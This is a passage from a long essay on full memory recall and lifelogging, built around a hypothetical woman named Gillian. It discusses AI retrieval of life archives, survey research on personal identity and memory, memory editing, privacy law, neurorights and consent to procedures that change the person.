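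Zheng and colleagues used the language models qwen-plus and GPT-4o-mini. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of these and would probably score higher. But the test was easy in other ways, because the text contained no transcription errors and the archive covered only a year. Accuracy fell each quarter as the archive grew, and Gillian's archive would cover sixty years.

People can already buy much of the hardware. Zheng and colleagues name Ray-Ban Meta, RayNeo and Xiaomi glasses and the Plaud recorder as devices that could keep a microphone on all day, and HippoCamera is a free download. The market is unsettled, however. In 2025 Amazon bought Bee, which made a wristband that listens to conversations. That December Meta bought Limitless, and Limitless stopped selling its recording pendant. Someone who wants a record of her whole life therefore has to consider who will be keeping it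 in forty years, as well as whether the people around her agreed to be recorded.

### Looking up the week of the letter

If Gillian did have a complete recording from 1985, she could use it to find out whether she wrote to the college before her father fell ill. She would need to know when both events happened, and the systems Zheng and colleagues tested were weak on dates and combining events. But she could use an assistant to find the two recordings and then check the dates herself. An archive is most useful here because the recording stays the same however often she returns to it, while her memory may change.

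Her motive would be harder to look up. The recording might include her telling Keith that she felt sick at the thought of the college, or it might only show her quietly licking an envelope. If she watched it and became certain she had been afraid, she might be remembering the fear or inferring it from her own face, just as she might with the photograph of lunch.

None of these studies shows whether such a memory could come back without a recording. The users had recorded the events on purpose, usually only days or months earlier, and had a picture or a voice to prompt them. Gillian has no film of that autumn. Mrs B's results suggest that a good cue can help a person remember far more than they could unaided, even after brain damage, but she got her cues while the events were still recent.

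A procedure that worked inside Gillian's head would also give her no record to check her memories against, and a false memory can feel as certain as a true one. REMORA, by contrast, is meant to show which conversation an answer came from. An afternoon of full recall wouldn't protect her from retrieval-induced forgetting for long either. If she described Keith's last visit and the week of the letter to her daughter at supper, the episodes closest to those might already be getting harder to recall.

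## What people say about memory, the self and enhancement

Gillian's daughter would probably spend that supper trying to work out whether her mother had changed. Researchers have asked members of the public to judge similar cases, most of them invented. Nearly all these cases are about people who lose something, such as their memories or their conscience. Very few are about gaining memories, so applying the answers to Gillian takes some guesswork.

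### Whether people think they could survive without their memories

Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity*, found that people's answers depend on how the question is framed. *How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, describes two of the surveys. In one, Nichols and Bruno asked participants what a future person would need in order to be the same person as them, and over 70% mentioned something psychological, such as memory or personality. When asked directly, over 80% denied that someone with none of their memories could be them.

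The other survey used a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Participants imagined that surgery would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits, and that doctors would then give them a series of painful injections. They overwhelmingly agreed that they would feel the pain, which they could do only if they still existed.

Tierney and colleagues conclude that people have at least two ideas of what they are. One is a collection of traits and memories. The other is whoever will feel their future experiences, such as the prick of a needle, and people can imagine feeling these without considering what their personality will be like. To test this, Tierney and colleagues led some participants to believe that people's identities change a great deal in early adulthood, and others that they hardly change. Those who expected great change thought they deserved less punishment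 for cheating in an exam a year earlier, but they were just as anxious as the others about a future root canal.

Full recall could affect the first idea in either direction. If Gillian relived taking money from the till at twelve, the girl who did it might seem much closer to her, or she might notice how little they have in common. She would not judge this impartially. Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2019) describe how people can protect a good opinion of themselves by treating past wrongs as the acts of a very different past self.

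### Memory compared with morality

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked which parts of the mind matter most to identity. In the first of five online studies, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car crash. Each participant read one of five versions of the story and rated their agreement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

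The average rating was 2.3 when the operation left Jim's mind unchanged and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 when he had lost all his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. Since 4 was neutral, participants leaned slightly towards saying that Jim had survived the loss of his memories. This is hard to reconcile with the 80% who said they could not survive such a loss themselves, though people may judge a stranger's case differently from their own.

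The story said that Jim otherwise thought and acted as before, but not everyone accepted this. One participant wrote that without anything he had learned growing up, Jim would have a different character and so be a different person. Memory may therefore seem important partly because people expect losing it to change someone's character.

The second study separated different kinds of memory. Its 209 participants imagined pills that would each permanently remove one thing from someone's mind, and rated from 0% to 100% how much each pill would change the person.

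| What the pill removes | Average change to the person |
|---|---|
| Traumatic memories | 66% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64% |
| Cherished memories of time spent with parents | 53% |
| Knowledge of maths | 45% |
| Short-sightedness | 32% |
| Knowing how to play the piano | 30% |
| Memories of commuting to work | 22% |

Moral traits averaged 61% and memories 39%. Strohminger and Nichols argue that memories matter to identity mainly through their connection with other people, which would explain why the commute scored so low. Traumatic memories, however, scored higher than the average moral trait, so whether morality outweighs memory depends a good deal on which memories are compared.

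Most of the memories Gillian would recover are more like the commute than like time with her parents. If people judge gains as they judge losses, they would think that remembering thousands of mornings at bus stops had barely changed her, but that remembering Keith's last visit or the week of the letter might change her a good deal.

The fifth study included gains as well as losses. Seventy-nine people imagined meeting a friend they had not seen for forty years and rated how far various changes would alter his "true self". Remembering experiences more vividly, the gain most like Gillian's, scored 38%, compared with 49% for having faded childhood memories and an average of 62% for moral changes, such as becoming cruel or generous. But the friend's memory could have improved at any point in those forty years, whereas Gillian gets sixty years back in an afternoon. People can also think that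 someone's true self has changed without thinking that he has ceased to exist.

Taylor, Kalbach and Rose report three studies in which people's judgements of identity depended directly on whether someone kept their purpose in life, and not on their morals. On this account, people might think Gillian had changed most if she came out of the chair convinced she should have been a musician.

### Husbands and wives of people with dementia

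Because these cases are imaginary, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) also questioned 248 people who had watched someone close to them change, usually a husband or wife. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest, tactless or cold. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The questions included whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, and whether they were still the same person underneath.

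Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest loss of identity, and relatives of people with ALS the least. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change contributed to the reported loss, holding the others constant. Moral change scored 0.73, where 0 means no relationship. Difficulty with language had a small effect (0.15), and the effect of memory loss was indistinguishable from zero (−0.03).

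They conclude that memory loss has no measurable effect on whether people still seem to be themselves. The evidence is weaker for the Alzheimer's patients, whose memory problems are central to the illness. In a separate analysis of that group, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, more than half the figure for moral change (0.52). With only 114 patients, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero, but a moderate effect remains quite possible. Another study, *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?*, supports the original conclusion. It found no correlation between memory problems and how far carers felt their relationship had continued.

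Strohminger and Nichols recruited participants through online support groups, and the same person rated both the patient's morals and identity. A wife who feels that she is living with a stranger may describe her husband as less loyal because of that feeling, which would make the link between morals and identity look stronger than it is.

These are also judgements about somebody else. Gillian's daughter can't see how many of her mother's memories have returned, but she will notice if her mother is short with her. Gillian might feel transformed by what she has remembered while her daughter sees no difference.

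### Changes for the better and for the worse

Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron bar through his skull in 1848, is the usual example of someone who became a different person. In the traditional story, whose accuracy historians dispute, a kind man became cruel and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) wondered whether his friends would have said this if a cruel man had become kind.

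He gave 140 people one version or the other, then described two characters who disagreed about it. Art thinks that Phineas has changed but is still the same person. Bart thinks that Phineas no longer exists and somebody else has taken his place. On a scale from 1 (agree with Art) to 7 (agree with Bart), the average was 2.61 when Phineas became kind and 3.26 when he became cruel. The two changes were equally large, so people must have been responding to something besides the size of the change. Both averages were closer to Art's view, though, and the difference was fairly small.

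Tobia found the same pattern with Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants but fears he will lose his ideals as he ages. He makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan even if he later asks her not to. People were more inclined to think the older man was someone else, and could not release her from the promise, when he had turned against giving the land away than when he had come to support it.

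People judge themselves in much the same way. In five studies, Molouki and Bartels (2017) found that people generally expected improvements to be less disruptive to their sense of self than changes for the worse. Changes they wanted or expected were also less disruptive. Gillian would want and expect a better memory, but she might not want or expect to learn that she had been afraid.

It is therefore hard to predict how people will judge an enhancement that improves memory but alters values. Tobia mentions the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes Charlie Gordon, a man with a learning disability, exceptionally intelligent. Some readers think the operation reveals who Charlie really is, yet it also leaves him crueller and more selfish. Suppose that after the afternoon Gillian is less patient with people who rely on her. Her daughter may think she has become selfish, while an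 old friend may think she has stopped letting people use her. If Tobia's result applies here, the daughter will be more likely than the friend to say that Gillian isn't the same woman.

These experiments don't pair a better memory with worse values, so they can't show how people would weigh one against the other. The higher ratings for moral traits suggest that a noticeable loss of kindness would count for more than recovering any number of everyday memories.

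### What the answers can establish

Tobia considers two interpretations of his results. If becoming kinder or crueller does affect whether someone survives, people are responding to something relevant. That would be surprising, since Gage had the same body and the same parents whichever way he changed. If it doesn't affect survival, people are responding to something irrelevant, which is a reason to distrust their judgements as evidence about survival.

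Participants may also be exaggerating, as when someone says "I'm not myself today". As *One—But Not the Same* points out, calling a man "he" throughout his story already treats him as one individual. Tobia's characters help with this, because Bart says outright that Phineas has ceased to exist. But participants could still choose a number nearer to Bart just to show how shocking they found the change. *Folk concepts of person and identity*, a reply to Nichols and Bruno, doubts that such experiments can adequately distinguish numerical identity from similarity. It also reports evidence that people don't think psychological continuity is necessary for identity. *The moral self and moral duties* argues that judgements of similarity can't explain all the earlier findings, though it accepts that its own experiment could not fully separate similarity from numerical identity.

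Even if nine people in ten said that Gillian had survived the afternoon, this would show how they use the words "same person", not whether she had survived. A differently worded question might produce a different majority. Surveys do have some bearing on the philosophy, because philosophers often support a theory by saying what anyone would think about a case. If half the public thinks otherwise, that support is weaker, though the theory may still be right.

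### What people would take a pill to improve

People can believe they would survive a change and still not want it. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their abilities and temperament. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are. For example, they were more willing to improve their concentration than their social comfort.

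Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits from least to most fundamental. Rote memory came second, after reflexes. Episodic memory came sixth, making it less fundamental than musical ability and absent-mindedness, and kindness came last. The most common worry about enhancing fundamental traits was that it would make people less authentic.

People rank episodic memory low, even though many say they could not survive the loss of their memories. These views are compatible because Riis and colleagues asked about an ability, and someone can regard her memories of her brother as essential to her without caring much whether she is good at remembering things in general. Total access would improve the ability, so people might find it fairly easy to accept. Full recall would change what Gillian knows about her own life, and perhaps also her mood and self-confidence,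 which came sixteenth and seventeenth on the list.

How a company describes its product also affects whether people want it. When advertisements said a drug would enable people to be who they fundamentally were, rather than enhance who they were, participants became more interested in changing a fundamental trait, and their preference for changing less fundamental traits disappeared. Someone selling the afternoon to Gillian would therefore do better to offer her the rest of her own story than an improved self, even though the procedure would be the same.

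How morally acceptable participants found an enhancement drug strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

### Reactions to a camera that remembers for its owner

Those drugs were hypothetical, but people can already buy a device that records their lives. In *Black Mirror?*, Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) studied online reactions to the Looki L1, a wearable camera that went on sale in August 2025. It films short clips, which AI turns into daily summaries and an archive that the owner can query. The researchers collected 2,711 comments in English and 2,342 in Chinese, posted up to December 2025 on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform. They used software to group the comments in each language by topic, then read samples from each group to identify themes.

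Many commenters in both languages compared the camera to dystopian fiction. One wrote that "1984 wasn't supposed to be a product roadmap". Some thought they had lost their privacy years ago anyway, and others asked whether it was legal to film strangers without their consent. But many thought the camera could help people with dementia or ADHD, and some welcomed not having to keep a diary. Quite a few just asked about the price, the battery and the subscription.

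Commenters in English often imagined using the recordings against people they knew. They called the camera "anti-gaslighting tech", meaning it would expose anyone who lied about what they had said or done, and one looked forward to "the amount of arguments I could win". They also worried about hackers and large technology companies. Commenters in Chinese wrote more about employers using such devices to exploit their workers, governments keeping records on every citizen, and the technology being inevitable.

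Ma and colleagues attribute this contrast partly to culture. It could also arise because Xiaohongshu and TikTok users were responding to different posts. The study doesn't give the share of comments in each theme, so it shows the range of reactions but not how common each one is. It also covers a single product, and people who joked under a video may not have thought for long about buying the camera.

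In these reactions, people mostly asked who else would see the recordings and what they would do with them, and hardly anyone asked whether the owner would remain the same person. One person warned, "You lose it and now someone has your whole life." An afternoon of full recall would leave no archive to lose, though Gillian's daughter might still dread the arguments.

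## Whether enhancing memory is good for the person and fair to others

If Gillian survives the afternoon with her life story more or less intact, she still has to decide whether it is worth having. That decision also affects her daughter, her former husband and everyone else she remembers.

### What a fuller memory is good for

The simplest argument for recording a whole life starts from the photographs, videos and years of chat logs that people already keep. People value these records largely because they help them remember. Aeon's *If memory is precious to you then go ahead and record everything!* argues that recording the rest of life would be valuable for the same reason. Memory gives people pleasure, supports their identity and helps them make practical decisions, and a record would extend all of these benefits. Ideally, recording would take no more effort than keeping a chat log, and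 software would transcribe the record, make it searchable by date or tag, and edit together the best parts.

Things can have the same kind of value in different amounts. People photograph a birthday because they expect to want the pictures, so what they leave unrecorded is mostly what they cared about less. The argument is stronger for moments whose importance nobody could have known at the time. Gillian would never have thought to film Keith when he came to borrow a ladder, but she might now give up most of her photographs for that film.

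Fuller memory could also improve decisions, because people often choose by what they remember. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. On another trial the men did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and some more. They seem to have judged each trial by its worst moment and its end, and ignored how long it lasted. Someone who could accurately recall how every moment felt might choose better. A video recording wouldn't have helped these men much, because it wouldn't have shown how much pain they felt.

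Barnett (2020), in *The case for lifelogging as life extension*, argues that a record can preserve part of the person. He writes for people who hope that freezing their brains after death will let some future technology revive them. He regards death as gradual, so he thinks a revival might bring back only part of someone. Recordings, he argues, could fill in what freezing or dementia had destroyed. He suggests starting small, for example by saving video calls if the other person agrees.

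Whether this would extend anyone's life depends on what makes someone numerically the same individual over time. On Parfit's wider versions of the psychological criterion, recordings of Gillian could help link her to a revived woman. If Gillian is an organism, the recordings might help that woman learn about Gillian's past, but they would not affect whether she is Gillian. Even on Parfit's view, sixty years of video would preserve far more of what Gillian did than of what she believed or intended.

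### Enhancing a memory and editing one

Someone might want these benefits and still worry that enhancement would make her life less authentically her own. In 2011 the philosopher Alexandre Erler argued that memory enhancement does not inherently raise this problem, and that the main threat comes from memory editing, which means changing, removing or adding the content or feeling of particular memories.

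Erler gave two reasons. Editing can leave someone with a false picture of her life, and it can stop her responding to past events as she has reason to. Other philosophers have taken up his example of Liz, who uses memory editing to cope with memories of bullying at school. If Liz erases the memories, she is wrong about what her schooldays were like. If she only dulls them, she still knows the facts but may no longer feel the anger that the bullying gives her reason to feel.

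Accurate total access would do neither of these things to Gillian. But if an operator kept her so calm while she relived Keith's funeral that the memory never upset her again, that would be editing, even if she now remembered every hymn.

Selective recall is harder to classify. Suppose that in the autumn when she was 19, Gillian spent 70 evenings helping in the shop and 20 dreading the thought of playing in front of strangers. She now remembers eight of the shop evenings and two of the others. A device then brings back 60 more shop evenings, because she marked those as important.

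Every recovered evening really happened, and the device has removed nothing, so Gillian knows more about that autumn than she did. But her overall picture of it has become less accurate. Evenings of dread used to make up a fifth of those she remembered, close to their true share of 22%, and now make up 2 in 70, or 3%. Reviving sixty evenings of helping her father may also strengthen her pride in having stayed, and make it harder for her to feel whatever she has reason to feel about the letter. The device therefore enhances memory but has both of the effects for which Erler criticised editing. Retrieval-induced forgetting could make matters worse by weakening her memory of the two evenings of dread.

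A company therefore can't show that its product is harmless by proving that it adds true memories and removes none. This is consistent with Erler, who said only that enhancement is not a serious threat by its very nature.

A photograph album is selective too, and few people think albums make their owners inauthentic. But the owner of an album knows that somebody chose the pictures, whereas the evenings in the shop would come to Gillian's mind with no sign that they had been selected. She would be better protected if she could see what the device had left out and ask for that too.

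Editing memories can make someone's picture of the past more accurate. For example, it could erase her false memory of a childhood balloon flight, which came from a doctored photograph.

### Whether it matters how she changes

Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, distinguishes two kinds of theory about when a person remains authentic through change. On a "conservation" view, she remains authentic as long as certain characteristics survive, such as her core values. On a "process" view, any characteristic can change, provided it changes in the right way, for instance through a free choice or better self-knowledge.

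Leuenberger favours the process view, partly because a conservation view implies that a thoroughly bad person should stay as he is. People tend to avoid this conclusion by assuming that everyone is good deep down. But what they count as good depends on their own values, and even a lifetime of bad behaviour could not disprove the assumption. She also points out that if a hypnotist makes someone dislike apples, the dislike is inauthentic even though it is not central to who that person is.

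These views lead to different judgments about Gillian. If being the daughter who stayed is one of her core characteristics, then on a conservation view losing it counts against what happened that afternoon, whether or not the story was true. On a process view, learning the truth is one of the best ways to lose it. Someone who holds a process view can still object to the speed of the change, since Leuenberger lists the time a technique takes to work among the properties to examine.

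Leuenberger also distinguishes three parts of a memory that a technique might alter: its factual content, the sensory-like experience of being there again, and the awareness of the event as part of one's own past. R.B. kept the first two after his accident but lost the third. Anyone who offers to restore Gillian's memories should therefore say which of these parts they can bring back.

In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) propose that people may decide for themselves whether to modify their memories, as long as they do not harm others or, in certain ways, themselves, and have no duty to keep the memories in question. A witness to an assault, for example, might have a duty not to erase the memory before the trial. The paper also discusses truthfulness, self-knowledge, agency and whether people still react to wrongdoing as they should.

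That last condition rarely applies to full recall, which erases nothing on purpose. A different question is whether Gillian could have a duty not to recover a memory. Suppose her former husband once told her a secret, regretted it, and was relieved when she forgot. She had promised only not to repeat the secret, so she probably doesn't wrong him by remembering it, though the promise will matter again once she does.

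### Her family's version of the story

Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, thinks this debate should be about autonomy, because other people help to make a person's identity. Most of the debate instead treats authenticity as something a person has or lacks on her own. Zawadzki draws on the philosopher Françoise Baylis, who describes identity as a balance between how a person sees herself and how others see her. Others may endorse, tolerate, dismiss or dispute the story she tells about herself. If they dispute it, she can tell it more convincingly, revise it, give way, explain why they are mistaken, or find more accepting company.

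Gillian's daughter grew up believing that her mother had given up music for Grandad. She may not want to hear that her mother was frightened, and Gillian's cousins may refuse to believe it. For Zawadzki, it matters ethically whether Gillian then settles on an account of herself autonomously or because others have pressed it on her. He is discussing technologies that dull or deactivate memories, but the difficulty may be greater for recovered ones, because nobody else in the family undergoes the recall procedure.

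Hilde Lindemann, another philosopher Zawadzki discusses, thinks neither the person nor her relatives automatically know best. In her view, the more credible story is the one that better explains the evidence, fits what the person has done, and gives due weight to what is important in her life. By these criteria, neither version of Gillian's story is clearly more credible. Fear explains the letter better, but if Gillian spent years caring for her father, the family's version fits most of what she did afterwards.

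### If memory is unreliable anyway

Some philosophers think these objections give particular memories too much importance. They argue that autobiographical memory is too unreliable to be the foundation of anyone's identity. People's life stories already survive constant revision, so they should also survive a technology that revises a few more memories.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that narrative identity requires keeping particular memories intact, but it doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. The men who put the toaster in the wrong room still knew they had spent the time doing chores in an apartment. Errors that small give people little reason to stop caring whether they remember the main events of their lives correctly.

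The argument also weakens the case for enhancement. If a life story works well enough whether or not it is true, then Gillian, who has managed with hers for forty years, has less to gain from checking it. Someone who uses the unreliability of memory to defend editing can't also say that people badly need better memories to know who they are.

### Regret, grief and trauma

AJ found her remembering exhausting, but people with ordinary memories can also make themselves miserable by going over the past. Rumination, as psychologists use the word, is thinking repeatedly about one's distress and its causes without doing anything about them. Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow questioned students in California about this habit two weeks before the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989. Seven weeks after the earthquake, the students who had already tended to ruminate were more depressed than the others,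 even allowing for how depressed they had been before.

A few recurring memories are enough for someone to ruminate. If Gillian already lies awake over Keith's last visit, total access would let her go over it in far more detail. It might also stop her worrying, if she finds that she wasn't short with him after all.

A system that chooses which memories to show people can hurt them without anyone intending it. In December 2014, Facebook offered its users a cheerful summary of their year. Eric Meyer, a web designer whose six-year-old daughter had died that summer, found that his summary showed her face surrounded by drawings of people dancing. He had plenty of pictures of her and didn't mind looking at them, but he was upset that he had no say in when he saw this one.

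There is some evidence that going over a traumatic memory in full in one sitting can hinder recovery. Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs studied people who had gone to hospital after road accidents. Soon after the accident, a randomly chosen group spent about an hour describing it in detail and talking about their feelings. Three years later, among people who had been badly distressed at the start, those who had the session were still doing poorly, while those who had not had it had largely recovered. Exposure therapy, which helps many people with post-traumatic stress disorder, also has them describe the event in detail, but they return to the same memory with a therapist over several weeks.

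Gillian's worst memories are decades old, so a trial of people in their first days after an accident is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the format of her afternoon is the less promising one, because she would go through each painful event only once, and quickly.

The same memories may also be valuable to her. Przemysław Zawadzki and Agnieszka Adamczyk argued in 2021 that removing or softening painful memories could weaken someone's sense that she can control her life and make her own decisions. It could also deprive her of what psychologists call a redemption sequence, in which something bad leads to something good, as when a bereaved person goes on to help others through bereavement. Guevara and Muñoz quote this argument in *Disembodied neurorights?* (2026).

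This is an argument against editing, and it gives full recall some support. If Gillian was once too frightened to go to the college, she can't find a use for that fear until she knows about it. Knowing about it might make her kinder to a granddaughter who wants to give up the violin. But people don't always find a use for their suffering, and she would need time to find one.

### Proof in a quarrel

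"The Entire History of You", a 2011 episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, imagines a world in which most people have a "grain", an implant that records everything they see and hear and can replay it on any screen. At a dinner party, Liam, a young lawyer, notices how his wife Ffion laughs at a joke made by an old friend, Jonas. He replays the laugh that night. Ffion has told him that she and Jonas were together for a week. When he presses her, she says it was a month, then six months, and he plays her own words back to her. He eventually learns that she slept with Jonas around the time she conceived their daughter, and makes her show him the recording. At the end, alone in the house, he watches scenes from his marriage and cuts the grain out of his head.

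Postma (2016), in *The Ethics of Lifelogging*, reads the episode as showing two risks, "pernicious memory" and "pernicious surveillance", and how such devices could change people and their relationships. Liam's replaying of his recordings is an obvious example of the first. An example of the second is an early scene in which airport security staff look through his recent recordings before he can fly.

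Liam's suspicions were correct, however. A defender of the grain could say that the affair damaged the marriage and the grain merely revealed it, and that Liam was entitled to know whether the child was his. This is a reasonable defence of using a record to settle an important question of fact, but it is less persuasive for the evening he spent replaying Ffion's laugh. The recording could show him exactly how she had laughed, but not what she felt.

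*The Entire History of You and Knowing Too Much* (2020) argues that a device like this would inevitably put pressure on privacy, on trust and on people's ability to create and tell their life stories. Trust would be under pressure even in a marriage where nobody has an affair. Today, if a wife says she was at work, her husband has to decide whether to believe her. If they both have grains, he can ask to see the recording, and if she refuses, she looks as if she lied. Even if she agrees, his asking shows that he didn't take her word for it.

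A couple with perfect memories could still forgive each other, because forgiveness does not require forgetting. In fact, nobody can forgive a wrong that she doesn't remember. In his sermons on forgiveness, Joseph Butler was mainly concerned that people should not let resentment turn into revenge, and someone with an excellent memory can do that. Forgiving may even make forgetting easier. In a 2014 experiment, Saima Noreen and colleagues asked people to imagine suffering various wrongs and to say whether they would forgive each one. When later told to forget the details, people did so more successfully for the wrongs they had said they would forgive.

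Forgetting does spare people from having to forgive many things, though. Gillian and her former husband must have said hundreds of unkind things to each other that neither now remembers. Full recall would bring his remarks back to her, long after he could usefully apologise. It would also bring back her own, along with the afternoons when he was kind. Like the father in Chiang's story, she might learn that she owes some apologies herself. The effect on her would depend largely on whether she searched her memories for ways to win arguments, as some of the people who commented on the wearable camera said they would. She would also have an unfair advantage in any argument with her former husband, because only she could quote what they said in 1994.

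Dodge and Kitchin (2007), in *Outlines of a world coming into existence*, see forgetting as a freedom that designers should build into such systems, so that records gradually lose details and contain errors, as memories do. Such records would be harder to use as evidence against anyone, but they also wouldn't give Gillian the exact dates she needs to check her story about the letter. Letters, photographs and email also made the past harder to forget, and people still forgive each other. Letting couples agree on what to delete may be enough.

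### The people who appear in the memories

Everyone Gillian has known appears in her memories. None of them agreed to this, and people don't normally think they had to. A neighbour who cried in the shop in 1979 might be uncomfortable to learn that Gillian now remembers it as clearly as the neighbour does. But as long as the memory stays in Gillian's head, the neighbour is relying on Gillian's discretion, just as she was in 1979.

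Total recording changes this, because other people can watch, copy or steal a recording. In *Dredging Up the Past*, Allen (2008) warned that such recording could encourage people to overvalue passing details of their lives, and that it offered great scope for emotional blackmail, exploitation, prosecution and social control by governments. She found that privacy law at the time placed few meaningful limits on these uses.

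Even very short recordings affect the people nearby. A 2016 article from Loyola University Chicago describes Kapture, a bracelet that recorded continuously and held the last 60 seconds of sound. Ten years later, Apple gave its watches a feature called Live Rewind, which transcribes the previous 15 seconds when the wearer activates it. *What does recording even mean?* (2026), from Things That Caught My Attention, accepts that holding sound for a few seconds is technically recording but argues that this isn't the main issue. People often try out unfinished ideas when they talk, and listeners make allowances for that. They make fewer allowances for written words, so someone whose half-formed remark is transcribed on a friend's watch loses some of that leniency.

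The law treats recording differently from remembering. California and several other US states require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it, while federal law requires only one participant's agreement. The European Union exempts purely personal or household activities from its data protection rules, but its Court of Justice interpreted this narrowly in 2014. It held that the exemption did not cover František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner who had put up a camera after repeated attacks on his house, because the camera also filmed the public footpath. If Gillian wore a camera down the same street, it would film the same public space, so the exemption probably wouldn't cover her either.

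Asking everyone at a bus stop for permission is impractical, so some researchers have proposed software that blurs the face of anyone who hasn't agreed to appear. That would protect strangers with little loss to Gillian, who doesn't need to know who else was waiting for the bus. It would work less well for the people she most wants to see. Her daughter can agree or refuse, but Keith is dead, so whoever sets the rules must decide whether to leave his face blurred in his sister's archive.

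### The people who decline

At the dinner party in "The Entire History of You", a woman called Hallam says she has lived without a grain (a memory-recording implant) since somebody gouged hers out. The other guests find this odd. When Liam later attacks Jonas, she calls the police, who lose interest because she has no recording to send them. Nobody has forbidden her to live without a grain, but other people no longer make allowances for those who do.

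People with searchable records could also have an advantage at work over colleagues without them, a worry raised in the article from Loyola University Chicago. If half the surveyors in Gillian's old firm could recall every site they had ever visited, clients might ask for them by name, and the others would have to get the procedure or accept duller work. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) includes inequality and autonomy among the issues raised by implants that connect a healthy person's brain to a computer. People who can't afford an implant may fall behind, and others may feel they have to get one they don't want.

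Some benefits of enhanced memory depend on remembering more than other people do, and some don't. If Gillian relives an evening with Keith, nobody else is worse off. If she uses total access to win arguments or contracts, part of her gain is somebody else's loss, and that part would vanish if everyone had the same ability. A society could allow the first kind of use freely and still stop employers, insurers and courts from penalising people who say they don't remember. Such rules would be hard to enforce, since an employer can always give another reason for preferring the surveyor with the better memory.

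### A right to one's own mind

Some lawyers and ethicists have proposed "neurorights", which would protect people's brains and minds as existing rights protect their bodies. Two of these are directly relevant to Gillian. A right to mental integrity would protect her mind from harm. A right to personal identity, which some authors call psychological continuity, would protect her experience of herself as the same person over time. Guevara and Muñoz argue that any technology for changing memories should respect both rights.

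Guevara and Muñoz also think the debate has concentrated too much on the brain. Breathing, gestures, heartbeat and stress hormones all affect how people form and retrieve memories, and on one theory, retrieving a memory means partly reviving the bodily state that went with it. If so, a procedure that acted only on Gillian's nervous system might leave her brain and body in mismatched states. She might relive playing the piano at 19 while her 60-year-old hands lay in her lap. Guevara and Muñoz acknowledge the opposing view that memory consists mainly of information processing in the brain. Much of their evidence fits that view too, since the body can influence memory without being part of it. The clinical risk they describe also depends on a theory that may be wrong.

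The law already links mind and body to some extent. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi, through a headset he had bought. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It is the first global standard of its kind, but it is not legally binding.

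The proposed right to identity is the harder one to apply. Guevara and Muñoz want a guarantee that memory technologies will not disrupt the essential characteristics of someone's identity, such as personal growth and self-transformation. That combines the feeling of being the same person with the story someone tells about herself, which can change while the feeling stays the same. The right protects Gillian if it limits what companies and governments may do to her memory. But if it also limits what she may choose, it could prevent her from correcting her story about the letter, even though correcting it would be a kind of growth.

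Guevara and Muñoz add that regulators can reasonably tolerate more risk when a procedure might relieve an illness. Gillian is well, so on this principle the procedure would have to be much safer for her than for someone like Mrs B, who could barely remember last week.

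## Consenting to a change in the person who consents

However safe the procedure is, Gillian has to agree to it based on the values she has now. If the procedure changes those values, she will judge the result by different ones.

### What valid consent normally requires

Consent makes it acceptable to do something that would otherwise wrong a person, such as cutting them open in surgery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the requirement to obtain consent came to dominate medicine during the twentieth century, replacing the assumption that the doctor knows best. Ethicists usually require that the doctor disclose the relevant facts and that the patient understand them, have the capacity to decide, and decide voluntarily.

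Edward Jacobs (2023) explains in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* that these conditions ensure that doctors act only with permission and help patients choose what suits their own values. Permission alone can require very little knowledge. Someone who orders champagne at a club without asking the price has still agreed to pay for it. But in medicine, something has gone wrong if a woman who badly wants children accepts a treatment without knowing that it is likely to make her infertile.

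Disclosure would be difficult in Gillian's case because nobody knows much of what an honest information sheet would have to cover. She needs to know whether the procedure fills gaps with guesses, how much she will remember afterwards, and who chooses what she relives, but not the technical details. The operator can't tell her how often people come to harm, because nobody has had the procedure. He also can't tell her what she will learn about the letter.

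Gillian could understand such a sheet quite well. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything she ought to be told. But understanding that she might lose her pride in having stayed at home is easier than understanding what living without it would be like.

Capacity to consent normally includes being able to express a stable preference, understand the relevant information, appreciate how the decision will affect oneself, and reason about it. Gillian has all these abilities at lunch. By three o'clock she may be reliving an afternoon from when she was four. If the procedure suppresses her present knowledge, she won't know that she agreed to anything, or that she can ask to stop. Patients can usually withdraw during a long treatment, but Gillian might be unable to for most of the afternoon. Someone else would have to watch her and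 stop the machine at signs the two of them had agreed on beforehand.

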